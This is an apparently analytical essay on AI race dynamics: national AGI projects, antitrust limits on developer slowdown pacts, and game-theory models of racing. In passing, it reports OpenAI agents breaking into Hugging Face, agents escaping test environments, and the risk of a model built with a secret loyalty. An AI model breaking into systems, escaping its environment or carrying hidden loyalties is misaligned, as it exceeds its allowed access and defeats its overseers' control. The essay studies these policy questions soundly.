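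Chessen and Martell reject the idea that AGI would be a "wonder weapon". They expect it to be useful across the whole economy, so the country that applies it most widely would gain more than one that only invents it. James Fearon, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), doubts that AGI could make a nuclear-armed country defenceless. An attacker would have to destroy every weapon without having tested the plan in real conditions, while the defender could use decoys and move its forces unpredictably.

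The best reason to think Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could be wrong is recursive self-improvement, because it might turn a lead of a few months into one that rivals could never close. They accept that this could happen but reply that such rapid progress would also make it more likely that nobody stayed in control, in which case no country would have won.

If the winner does not take everything, a government has less reason to race. In a mathematical model by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*), a smaller prize for the winner leaves more room for a stable pause by both sides. But rivals also have less reason to sabotage a national project, and Katzke and Futerman's trap argument is also weaker, because it relies on the decisive advantage that the other critics doubt. A government programme might then look more like ordinary industrial policy, and companies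 could keep sharing information about jailbreaks.

Officials' beliefs may matter more than who is right. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume, argues that leaders act on what they expect from a technology rather than on what it can actually do. A government convinced that the winner takes everything will classify research and set tight deadlines, even if it is mistaken.

American policy on AI has so far been less extreme than the rhetoric. Rendall and colleagues note that President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but in October 2026 they did not see the level of secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. Washington had also repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China.

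### Could a project be stricter than the market?

Supporters of a national project can reply that competition between companies has done little to encourage caution. A government could make every team test its models and could stop work without worrying about customers or shareholders. It would also have better information for some tests because much of what is known about weapons of mass destruction is secret, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out.

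A national programme also does not have to be military. Chessen and Martell want the United States to copy the Apollo programme, which was public and civilian-led. Their programme would cost some $100 billion a year if it took the same share of the economy as Apollo, about 0.4 per cent. It would spend heavily on safety research and include diplomacy to avoid a dangerous escalation with China. Apollo was also a race against a rival superpower, so a government can compete without hiding everything. But Chessen and Martell regard the most expensive models as national assets that need protection from theft, which would require some secrecy.

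Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a bolder version of the argument in 2024. He wanted the United States to build a healthy lead and then, if necessary, use part of it to make superintelligence safe. Rendall and colleagues object that this works only if the country's leaders want to use the lead that way, and say the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment. Another problem, which follows from Katzke and Futerman's argument, is that a lead large enough to allow time for caution is also the kind most likely to provoke an attack.

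Stricter rules would not preserve cooperation, because a government project could test its models more thoroughly than any company does and tell nobody what it found. It might still choose to share some of its safety work. Rendall and colleagues note that during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A government could similarly release alignment methods, since no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. But the government would decide what to release, and outside researchers could not test the models themselves.

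## The view that one national project would end rivalry between developers

Some people accept that a national project would be secretive but think private competition is the greater danger. A developer that expects a rival to release first has a reason to cut safety tests short, and the others can't make it wait. If the government merged the developers into one project, they would have no domestic rivals, and one director could order everyone to stop.

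### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Aschenbrenner (2024) made the best-known version of this argument in *Situational Awareness*, more as a forecast than as a recommendation. He thought it absurd to expect the US government to let a start-up build superintelligence, and compared this to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. He expected officials in Washington to grow more worried around 2026 or 2027, after a frightening demonstration such as an AI system hacking critical systems on its own. He predicted that a government project would be under way some time between late 2026 and 2028, with a few hundred researchers at a secure site and trillions of dollars from Congress for chips and power.

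He did not think this required literal nationalisation. AI companies might work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, perhaps through a joint venture with cloud-computing firms, and the leading laboratories would merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). After the most dangerous period, the companies could sell civilian versions, as Boeing did when it went from making bombers to the 707 airliner.

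Aschenbrenner worried that the head of a private laboratory with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. He trusted courts, Congress and generals who refuse illegal orders more than any company's board, and noted that the special governance structures of AI laboratories had collapsed at their first test. He was apparently referring to OpenAI, whose board dismissed Altman in 2023, though he returned within days.

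Aschenbrenner's argument about safety bears more directly on cooperation. Western developers might all want to use part of their lead over China to make their systems safe, but each would need the others to wait too. He doubted that regulators could keep up when the situation changed weekly. In his example, safety tests on a new model are ambiguous and a three-month delay looks wise, but then intelligence reports indicate that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. A national project would have someone with the authority to decide what to do, whereas rival companies would have to negotiate. Aschenbrenner was confident that start-ups would decide worse than a government, but not that a government would decide well. Rival developers still have no shared limit on how fast they advance, which gives his argument some support.

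His political forecast has done less well. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach found in May 2026 that most of the technological predictions were holding up, but that no laboratories had merged, Congress had not provided trillions and the democracies had formed no coalition. Aschenbrenner also expected a shock to push Washington towards taking control, but the first large one did not. Two months after that review, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which was close to the kind of demonstration he had in mind. The White House responded with its voluntary accord, and none of the main bills in Congress would merge the companies. His forecast runs until 2028, so he may still be right.

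*An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, suggests that a government might not start such a project even if it took AI seriously, because with most military technologies it can keep the important secrets without controlling the whole industry.

### Two earlier proposals

The expectation that governments would step in predates OpenAI. Tomasik (2013), in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, thought that powerful militaries would have to be very naive to leave AGI in private hands indefinitely. He expected the American military to confiscate the work from Google or Facebook at some point, unless the military was already ahead in secret. He thought this might not happen if AI improved too suddenly for anyone to react, or if its developers hid or moved to a country that would protect them.

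Tomasik feared a race between governments, which he thought would encourage risk-taking and hostile uses of AI. Even so, he wrote that such a race could easily be preferable to a "Wild West race" among a dozen private developers, who might be unable to coordinate.

The number of participants makes a large difference. Suppose each has a 90 per cent chance of keeping its word, independently of the others. If two governments agree to slow down, each has a 90 per cent chance of seeing the other comply. If twelve developers agree, each has only a 31 per cent chance of seeing all eleven others comply. However, this comparison assumes that governments are as trustworthy as companies, and a secret state programme may be harder to check than a company with outside testers on its premises. Tomasik also noted that private developers might speed up once governments took the race seriously, although governments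 might then be able to impose a moratorium on them.

Samuel Hammond described a project that would leave the companies in existence in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). The government would compel OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to join a public-private venture under the Department of Energy or another civilian agency. They would disclose their plans in confidence, write shared safety protocols and work together on alignment. Hammond proposed three tiers, modelled on those for biological laboratories:

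- **Green:** companies could carry on freely with low-risk work on existing models.
- **Orange:** companies building models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, would have to disclose their plans, accept safety tests and outside audits, and keep the weights private.
- **Red:** companies could do the riskiest research, including the largest training runs, only in secure government data centres with no connection to outside networks.

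The disclosure rules would cover every AI company under American jurisdiction, so a developer could not gain an advantage by staying out, as it can with the Frontier Model Forum. Academics would also get access to large models, which would preserve more outside scrutiny than Aschenbrenner's secure site would.

But Hammond did not want to slow AI down. He wanted the government to spend several billion dollars on models far more powerful than companies could profitably build, so that researchers could learn about their dangers years in advance. He admitted that such a model might leap to superintelligence, but preferred to find out under controlled conditions. Companies would learn from the results too, so the project could shorten the time available for safety work.

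### The 2026 debate about public ownership

In 2026 government control of AI became a topic in ordinary politics, mostly for reasons unrelated to coordination among developers. Senator Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, was chiefly concerned with who would control AI and who would benefit from it. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) called for public ownership of more than half. The magazine also published a reply, *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026), which objected that AI is designed to cheapen labour and that a change of owner would not alter this.

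Fortune (2026) reported in July that President Trump was also considering government stakes. He had already taken stakes in Intel, U.S. Steel and several other companies (Meyerson, 2026). The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) proposed seizing the AI companies without paying their owners anything in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*. Even Altman has said that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

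Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders came closer to the argument about rivalry in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). They observed that the founders of both companies had distrusted corporate AI development and promised to do better, but then gave in to the same market incentives. If competition does this to companies whose founders set out to resist it, replacing the executives would not help much.

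Buying shares would leave most of those incentives in place. A government that owned half of both OpenAI and Anthropic would care less about which of them won a customer, and it might press both to be careful. But its shares would gain value as the companies grew, so it would also have a reason to let them hurry. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, raised a similar objection in the column that Fortune described, saying the government would stop being a regulator and become an investor that wants profits. Hammond's recent position is milder than his 2023 plan. According to *What AI nationalization could really look like*, he sees a plausible case for a public fund that would share in the companies' gains, but does not endorse voting shares or board seats for the government.

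Adam Thierer rejects both outright ownership and these softer arrangements in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that people discover which ideas work through competition, and that under nationalisation officials would choose which companies and technical approaches to support. He prefers broad taxes and general regulation. Thierer is mainly defending innovation, but his point also applies to safety research. Nobody yet knows which alignment methods will work on much more capable systems, so there is some value in several companies trying different ones. A single project could fund several teams, but its director could also shut down a team whose method would have worked.

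### What would change with only one project

Forethought, a research group, agrees in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that a merger would reduce racing between Western developers, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project could still race each other, and regulation could restrain separate companies without merging them. A merger would also remove the useful effects of competition. Rivals have reasons to look for faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and they may build safer products if customers can tell the difference. A single project should therefore be compared with several well-regulated companies rather than with an unregulated race.

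A single national project could help or hurt the United States in its race with China. Pooling Western computing power might lengthen the American lead and leave more time to pause later. But China might merge its own developers in response, perhaps more efficiently, and the American project could lose speed to bureaucracy and a narrower range of ideas. Even with a longer lead, a government that had justified the project by the need to beat China would find it politically harder to stop. This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's argument, because his director would have the authority to order a three-month delay but might not dare to use it.

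Aschenbrenner thought the need for security was almost enough to justify a national project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says that China has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories, though it warns that a national project would be hard to secure. Forethought notes that a single project would have fewer systems to defend and more help from the government. But it would be a more tempting target, so attacks might be more serious and come sooner. If it grew larger than the separate companies combined, it would have more people and buildings to protect than they do now. Forethought concludes that a merger would probably do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China. The government could instead provide strong security for several companies, or require it of them.

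Forethought opposes a single national project because it would concentrate power. Fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing, and no competitor would force the project to sell its best systems to the public. Someone inside could more easily build a model with a secret loyalty, which would raise the risk of a coup. Congress could write checks into the project's rules, and many companies could adapt its models and sell access to them. But these protections would be government policies that a later government could reverse, whereas competing companies limit one another's power whether or not the government wants them to.

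Aschenbrenner has much the same fear about chief executives. He proposes a chain of command like the one for nuclear weapons. But *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) points out that in the United States the president alone can decide to launch those weapons, and that most Americans are uncomfortable with this.

Forethought's best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good. It stresses that this is very uncertain, and also that nobody should be confident that centralising would be good. One of its reasons is that governments could feasibly regulate the race between Western companies. Two years later, Congress has still passed no law to do this. If that doesn't change, the case against a single project will be weaker than Forethought judged.

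### The Genesis Mission is a science programme

The United States already has a national AI programme, the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025. Federal officials have compared it to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, according to MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects*. Zhang (2026) explains in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that it aims to use AI to double American scientific productivity within a decade. Building AGI is not among its stated goals. CSIS's *The Genesis Mission* calls the programme a bet that AI can speed up research.

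In July 2026 more than 15 federal agencies committed over $5 billion to it, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). That is about one per cent of the planned spending on Stargate, the private data-centre venture, and it covers everything from childhood cancer to space telescopes. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) breaks down the first 278 projects by who leads them:

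| Lead organisation | Projects |
|---|---|
| Universities | 168 |
| National laboratories | 87 |
| Companies | 19 |
| Non-profit organisations | 4 |

The largest project is a three-year, $60 million effort to use AI to deliver nuclear plants faster and run them more cheaply. In October the Department of Energy added 12 awards worth $159 million, for work such as simulating a fusion device and designing enzymes. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) uses the term "Super Intelligence" for the AI in these projects, but they are research tools for particular fields, not attempts to build a system that outperforms the best people at everything.

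Genesis also depends on the companies that an AGI project would absorb. Power Magazine reports that industry supplies the frontier models and much of the computing power, while the national laboratories contribute data, expertise and machines such as particle accelerators. Twenty-four companies signed up as partners, and quite a few of them compete with each other, according to Briefly's *Inside the White House meeting on its AI Genesis Mission*. They can work together on Genesis fairly easily because they remain free to compete over their next models. The programme is also fairly open. The Department of Energy has released some models with open weights, which anyone can download, and Japan has joined in a $1 billion partnership.

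Genesis includes military work, such as speeding up the design and testing of conventional and nuclear weapon components. The Department of Energy also runs supercomputers and weapons laboratories, so it would be an obvious place for an AGI project. But the government would first have to take charge of frontier model training and the researchers who do it, and spend far more money.

Genesis is a small piece of evidence for Forethought's point that teams inside one programme can still race. Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026) reports that the first phase lasts nine months and that the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory expects only about a tenth of the projects to reach the second phase. Some scientists worry that teams will chase quick results to win second-round funding.

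### Working together under orders

A merged project would have fewer chances to make a fatal mistake than several rivals would. Suppose five developers each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging their next model safe, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one releases a dangerous model is about 41 per cent. For a single project with equally good judgement, it would be 10 per cent. If one bad release could cause a catastrophe, this is a strong argument for centralising.

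The advantage disappears if political pressure raises the project's own chance of error above 41 per cent. The project's mistakes would also be harder to catch. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, the testers did not work for the people whose models they were criticising. In a merged project, testers and developers would answer to the same director, who might already have promised the president a delivery date.

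Rival developers who cooperate voluntarily can refuse to join anything they think is reckless. They can also refuse to slow down, which is why Aschenbrenner and Hammond want the government to compel them. Under Hammond's plan, though, the companies would still exist and could object to what the government or a competitor was doing. Researchers in Aschenbrenner's project could object internally or resign, but they would have no other Western developer to join.

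## The view that cooperation to slow down is itself the danger

Amodei and Aschenbrenner both see rivalry between developers as dangerous, although they would deal with it differently. Many officials and competition lawyers think the rivalry is worth protecting, so they would not regret the collapse of an agreement to slow down. Their reasons are that a slowdown in the United States might help countries that keep going, and that an agreement among the largest companies to improve their products more slowly looks like the kind of deal competition law exists to prevent.

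### Sacks's challenge

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, distrusted Anthropic's warnings long before Amodei proposed pacing. In 2025 he accused the company of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", by which he meant that it was frightening officials into writing rules that suited it. Semafor reported at the time that the Trump administration saw Anthropic as hindering its efforts to stay ahead of China.

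If American developers slow down for six months and Chinese developers do not, the American lead shrinks by up to six months. Whatever Anthropic and OpenAI learn about safety in that time will make Chinese models safer only if Chinese developers adopt it. If the slowdown lasts longer than the American lead, the most capable AI in the world will come from developers who never agreed to slow down.

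Anthropic accepts much of this. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes an essay in which the company warned that a slowdown could "leave everyone less safe" if the least cautious developers used it to catch up. Anthropic concluded that a pause would have to cover several leading developers in more than one country, each able to check that the others had stopped. The remaining disagreement is over whether anyone could get such an agreement, especially with China.

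Sacks also argued that developers who wanted to slow down did not need Washington's permission (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*) and should not ask for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He would rely on product liability, which makes companies pay when their products hurt people, rather than require them to get approval in advance. A stricter version of product liability takes effect in Europe on 9 December.

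An advantage of liability is that each company decides for itself how careful to be, so there is no agreement for competition law to forbid. But a court can award damages only after the harm, and a company cannot pay more than it has. Amodei feared that a swarm of agents could soon do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, more than most companies could cover.

Sacks's two arguments are in tension, because American developers who slowed down on their own initiative would also give China time to catch up. He can hold both if he thinks the companies are bluffing. The companies have since taken small steps of the kind he dared them to take. OpenAI shelved a model and Anthropic delayed a training run, both without waiting for the government. But Anthropic had argued that a developer pausing alone would mainly change who was in the lead. Felstead also points to the 2023 open letter that asked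 every developer to pause for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused, in his view because none could be confident that the others would follow. A developer that wants a long slowdown therefore needs an agreement with its competitors, which raises questions of competition law.

### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an American law of 1890, prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". It covers only agreements, so a company that decides on its own to slow down does not break it. When competitors make an agreement, courts usually apply the "rule of reason", which weighs the agreement's benefits to competition against its harm. But they treat a few kinds of agreement, including those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal per se, which means that the companies cannot defend themselves by giving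 good reasons.

A joint slowdown closely resembles an agreement to limit output. If two developers each spend $10 billion a year on improving their models and both cut this to $5 billion, each saves $5 billion without losing customers to the other, while subscribers pay the same price for models that improve more slowly. Amodei thinks rivals could accept a slowdown because their relative positions would stay the same. A competition lawyer would find that suspicious, because cartels also make money by having rivals hold back together.

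Talks about safety standards are easier to defend than talks about slowing down, because each developer stays free to choose its own speed. Companies could agree on how to test whether a model helps with biological weapons, or share reports of agents escaping from test environments, and still race each other to release. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate suggests.

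However, a safety standard can be hard to distinguish from an agreement to slow down. If developers agree not to release any model until it passes a certain test, and they all know that passing will take about six months, the standard will affect customers in the same way as a six-month pause.

Felstead uses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett to show how the legal risk grows with the strength of the commitment. Under the scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops working on it, and the other developers are told and stop work on similar models. Work resumes once the danger has been investigated and the models meet agreed safety thresholds. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to stop. It is higher if each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, because one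 company's failed test still holds back another company's product. It is highest if the developers make a formal agreement with each other, since a court could find the agreement illegal per se.

To work, a pause needs a firm promise, a duty to notify the other developers, a way to verify compliance and a penalty for cheating. Felstead points out that these same features would prove to a court that an agreement existed and show its terms. If embedded evaluators were checking compliance with a shared speed limit, their reports would help developers trust each other, but would also be useful evidence for anyone who sued them.

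Developers may not be able to justify an agreement to slow down on safety grounds. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The engineers' association had banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to bad engineering and endanger the public. The Court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient with AI developers because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people outside any transaction. Felstead may be right, but bad engineering also endangers outsiders, such as people who use a badly designed bridge but had no part in hiring the engineer.

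### Why Amodei asked for a waiver and Altman did not

Amodei wanted a waiver because his plan includes a shared limit on speed, and he called some of the coordination the plan required "legally challenging". Altman replied that OpenAI need not wait for a waiver. That is true for work OpenAI does alone, and probably for discussing testing methods with competitors. But it might not be lawful for OpenAI and Anthropic to agree that neither will release its next model before a certain date.

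The day after Altman's statement, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). This was fairly safe legally if the companies discussed only how to test models, but Amodei thought they needed a waiver to discuss how fast to improve them.

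### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI unit in a federal court in northern California. They pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok, and want to represent paying subscribers across the country. Their complaint alleges that the four companies agreed to improve their competing products more slowly, and that this reduces the value of a subscription. They are asking for an injunction and three times the losses they can prove.

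The complaint relies almost entirely on press reports and executives' public statements. It contains no internal documents, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings. It treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other leaders' replies that day as acceptance, and describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Stan notes that it also uses the request for a waiver as evidence against the companies. According to the plaintiffs, Amodei's request shows that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait shows that they meant to go ahead anyway.

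The plaintiffs object to competitors deciding among themselves how to handle AI safety. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-making companies controlled its safety. The plaintiffs do not claim that the companies are lying about the dangers. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they have no objection to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

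None of the executives named a speed, a date or a model, which is an obvious weakness of the case. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that a complaint must give grounds to infer an agreement, and that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough. Several chief executives can separately conclude that AI is moving too fast. The weeks of talks that Lehane confirmed help the plaintiffs more than the public endorsements do, because they show direct contact between competitors. They do not show what the companies agreed, however, and he did not name SpaceX's AI unit among the participants.

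The plaintiffs would also struggle to prove a loss, because they sued within a week of the alleged agreement and would have to show how good Claude or ChatGPT would have been without the agreement. The injunction may be the more realistic aim, since a court can grant one to prevent future harm.

The judge appears not to have ruled by early December. In a case this new, the companies would normally start by asking the judge to dismiss it. If the judge refuses, the plaintiffs can demand emails, meeting notes and release plans, which would show whether the talks covered pace.

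### The dispute over an exemption

Congress came closer to granting an antitrust exemption than the reaction in September suggests. Earlier in 2026, senators had secured a narrow one for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). Congress had enacted no exemption when the subscribers sued, and they stress this in their complaint.

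Amodei's essay made the idea far more controversial. Within three days Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, notes that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Ferguson argued that regulation would keep new competitors out, while an exemption would let existing companies work together.

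Two Republican senators rejected an exemption the same day. Josh Hawley said he would never let three or four of the most powerful companies in history collude, and Ted Cruz said that if companies thought they were about to destroy the world, they should stop. *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’* (Mark, 2026) reproduces their remarks from Politico. In October the administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The article described the exemption that companies were seeking as broad, although Amodei had publicly asked for a narrow one.

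Suspicion of the companies extends beyond Republicans and people who want AI to move faster. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, published in the liberal magazine Washington Monthly, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse. They propose instead to put a structure around the safety talks until Washington has leaders prepared to take charge. They accept that developers may need to talk, but do not think this entitles them to an exemption.

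Amodei had answered a similar charge in August, when he said that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller ones (Fortune, 2026). This is a reasonable reply to the simplest version of the accusation. If the four leaders alone slowed down, smaller companies would catch up, so the agreement would be a poor way to protect a monopoly. Ferguson's version is harder to answer, because he was worried about an exemption combined with regulation. Even rules that apply only at the frontier would affect a smaller company just as it became a serious threat to the leaders.

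The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, questioned competition experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and most who answered also opposed an exemption. The most common view was that government guidance would be enough. Developers could describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge it, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. One expert said industries had long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another feared that if agencies could weigh safety against competition, they would soon weigh other fashionable social goals too.

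Guidance would help with talks about testing, but a joint limit on speed would still be legally risky. A letter from the Justice Department does not stop subscribers from suing, and Felstead notes that state attorneys general can also bring cases whatever federal enforcers decide. He thinks the cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop when their models cross specified capability thresholds. A company that obeys such a law is not conspiring with its competitors. Amodei's later legislative proposals would have this advantage, and they would also answer the plaintiffs' objection that private companies should not decide such things among themselves.

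### How the law could end cooperation by itself

Competition law could break up a joint slowdown even if every developer kept its word and no government started an AGI project. The threat of a case may be enough, because lawyers who have to consider years of litigation, treble damages and further lawsuits may advise a company to withdraw even if they expect to win.

The earlier calculation of when a bargain is worth keeping shows why trust would not help. A developer gained 10 if everyone complied with a slowdown and gave up 8 by taking part, so it needed to be more than 80 per cent confident that the others would comply. If taking part also carries an expected legal cost of 3, whether or not the others comply, the developer gives up 11 and should leave even if it is certain that everyone else will keep the agreement. For sharing information, where it gave up 1, an added legal cost of 0.5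 raises the confidence it needs only from 10 to 15 per cent.

Litigation can also discourage steps that are legal. If OpenAI postpones a model and Anthropic then delays a training run, each may have acted alone, but the plaintiffs in *Buist* can present the two decisions as part of the alleged agreement. A careful lawyer might tell a company not to mention competitors when explaining a delay, or to stop discussing safety with them while the case continues. The companies would then find it harder to learn from each other's accidents.

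Legal caution seems to slow even the easier forms of cooperation. The Frontier Model Forum, for example, spent a year on legal work for its information-sharing agreement. Felstead (2026) writes in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that fear of liability is already holding back developers who want to work together to prevent a catastrophe.

The lawsuit has not ended all cooperation among the companies. Eleven days after the subscribers sued, all four defendants signed the White House accord, which promises regular meetings. But they signed it alongside the president and accepted no limit on how fast they develop AI.

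## Whether rivalry by itself makes developers drop safety

Aschenbrenner, Amodei and Sacks make different guesses about how rival developers behave when nobody forces them to cooperate. Aschenbrenner expects them to cut safety tests short. Amodei thinks they can hold back together, and Sacks would let each decide for itself. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show what each of the three has to assume and how a military race would change the answer, but it cannot settle who is right about OpenAI or Anthropic.

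### A race that teams run only once

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. If the team wins, its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins.

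A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. The *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams all know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To overtake, the second team must choose a safety level just below *s* − Δ, so overtaking is worth about *s* − Δ to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*) on average. It will stay behind as long as

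*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of at most Δ/*e*, capped at 1, which is the result Armstrong and his co-authors give.

Suppose the lead is 0.1. With enmity of 0.2, the leader can keep its safety at 0.5 and stay in front. If enmity rises to 0.5 and the leader changes nothing, the second team gets 0.25 by staying behind and almost 0.4 by overtaking. To stay in front, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.2. With enmity of 1, it has to cut safety to 0.1, which means a 90 per cent chance of disaster. The technology and the size of the lead are the same in all three cases.

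Military rivalry acts like a rise in enmity, *e*. A company that loses to a commercial competitor loses customers, but it can still buy and use the winner's AI. An army may think that a working AI in enemy hands is nearly as bad as an AI disaster, which puts *e* close to 1. But a race between the United States and China would not necessarily raise enmity between two American developers. Their enmity might even fall if each would rather lose to the other than to China.

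### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. They thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when teams knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Capabilities in the model range from 0 to a maximum, *µ*, and skill matters more than recklessness when *µ* is large.

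Suppose all *n* teams choose the same *s*, and then one team lowers its *s* slightly. Its chance of winning rises by the reduction divided by *µ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than a rival winning. But its AI becomes more dangerous in the one case in *n* where it would have won anyway. These effects balance at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), again with a maximum of 1.

This formula multiplies enmity by the number of teams, so it can be applied to plans to merge developers into a national project. Five companies with enmity of 0.4 give *e* × *n* = 2, and so do two hostile national projects with enmity of 1. In this example, the mergers would not change the level of safety.

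The next table shows the chance of disaster for teams with the maximum enmity of 1 and a *µ* of 2, using the paper's formulas.

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

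More surprisingly, teams in the model can take greater risks when they know more about each other's progress. This seems to count against embedded evaluators, who would give rivals more of that information. A leader who knows that the second team is close behind has a reason to cut safety that a leader without that information lacks. But the teams in the model choose only once, at the same time, and cannot make an agreement or respond to a rival who breaks one. Armstrong and his co-authors also warned that secrecy can get in the way of the trust that agreements need.

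### A race with many rounds

Real developers release several models a year, so each can respond to what the others did last time. Suppose two developers have agreed to hold back, and each round brings one of these payoffs:

- *R*, the reward each gets when both keep the agreement
- *T*, the temptation, which a developer gets by breaking the agreement while the other keeps it
- *P*, the punishment each gets when neither keeps it

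A fourth number, δ, measures how much a payoff in the next round counts compared with the same payoff now. It is lower if a developer is impatient or doubts there will be a next round.

Suppose each developer keeps the agreement until the other breaks it, and then races for ever. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. Keeping the agreement is worth *R*/(1 − δ) in total. Breaking it brings *T* once and *P* in every later round, which is worth *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). Keeping it is at least as good if

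δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

Suppose *R* = 3, *P* = 1 and δ = 0.7, again only as illustrations. If *T* is 5, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5, and the agreement holds because keeping it is worth 10 and breaking it about 7.3. If a government then offers one developer a large contract to drop the restraint, raising *T* to 9, the threshold becomes 6/8, or 0.75. Breaking the agreement is now worth about 11.3, so the developer breaks it, even though it is as patient as before and trusts its rival just as much.

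An arms race could also strengthen the agreement. If both developers expect an all-out race to be much more dangerous than ordinary competition, *P* falls. With *P* at −1 instead of 1, the threshold for *T* = 9 is 6/10, and the agreement holds despite the government's offer. The result depends on whether the race does more to increase the reward for breaking the agreement or the fear of what would follow.

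The approach of AGI has a clearer effect, because it lowers δ. Even a perfectly patient developer has a δ of only 0.7 if it expects a 30 per cent chance each round that someone will build AGI and end the contest. Cooperation is therefore most fragile when developers think AGI is close, which is also when they most need it.

Governments' temptation to abandon cooperation might rise suddenly. Levin and Maas argued in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) that governments had little to gain from doing so while nobody knew how to build AGI. Once the remaining problems were mostly engineering, they argued, a government could make rapid progress with a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and its incentives could change almost overnight. They took the absence of any AI laboratory with multibillion-dollar annual funding as a sign that AGI research had not reached that stage.

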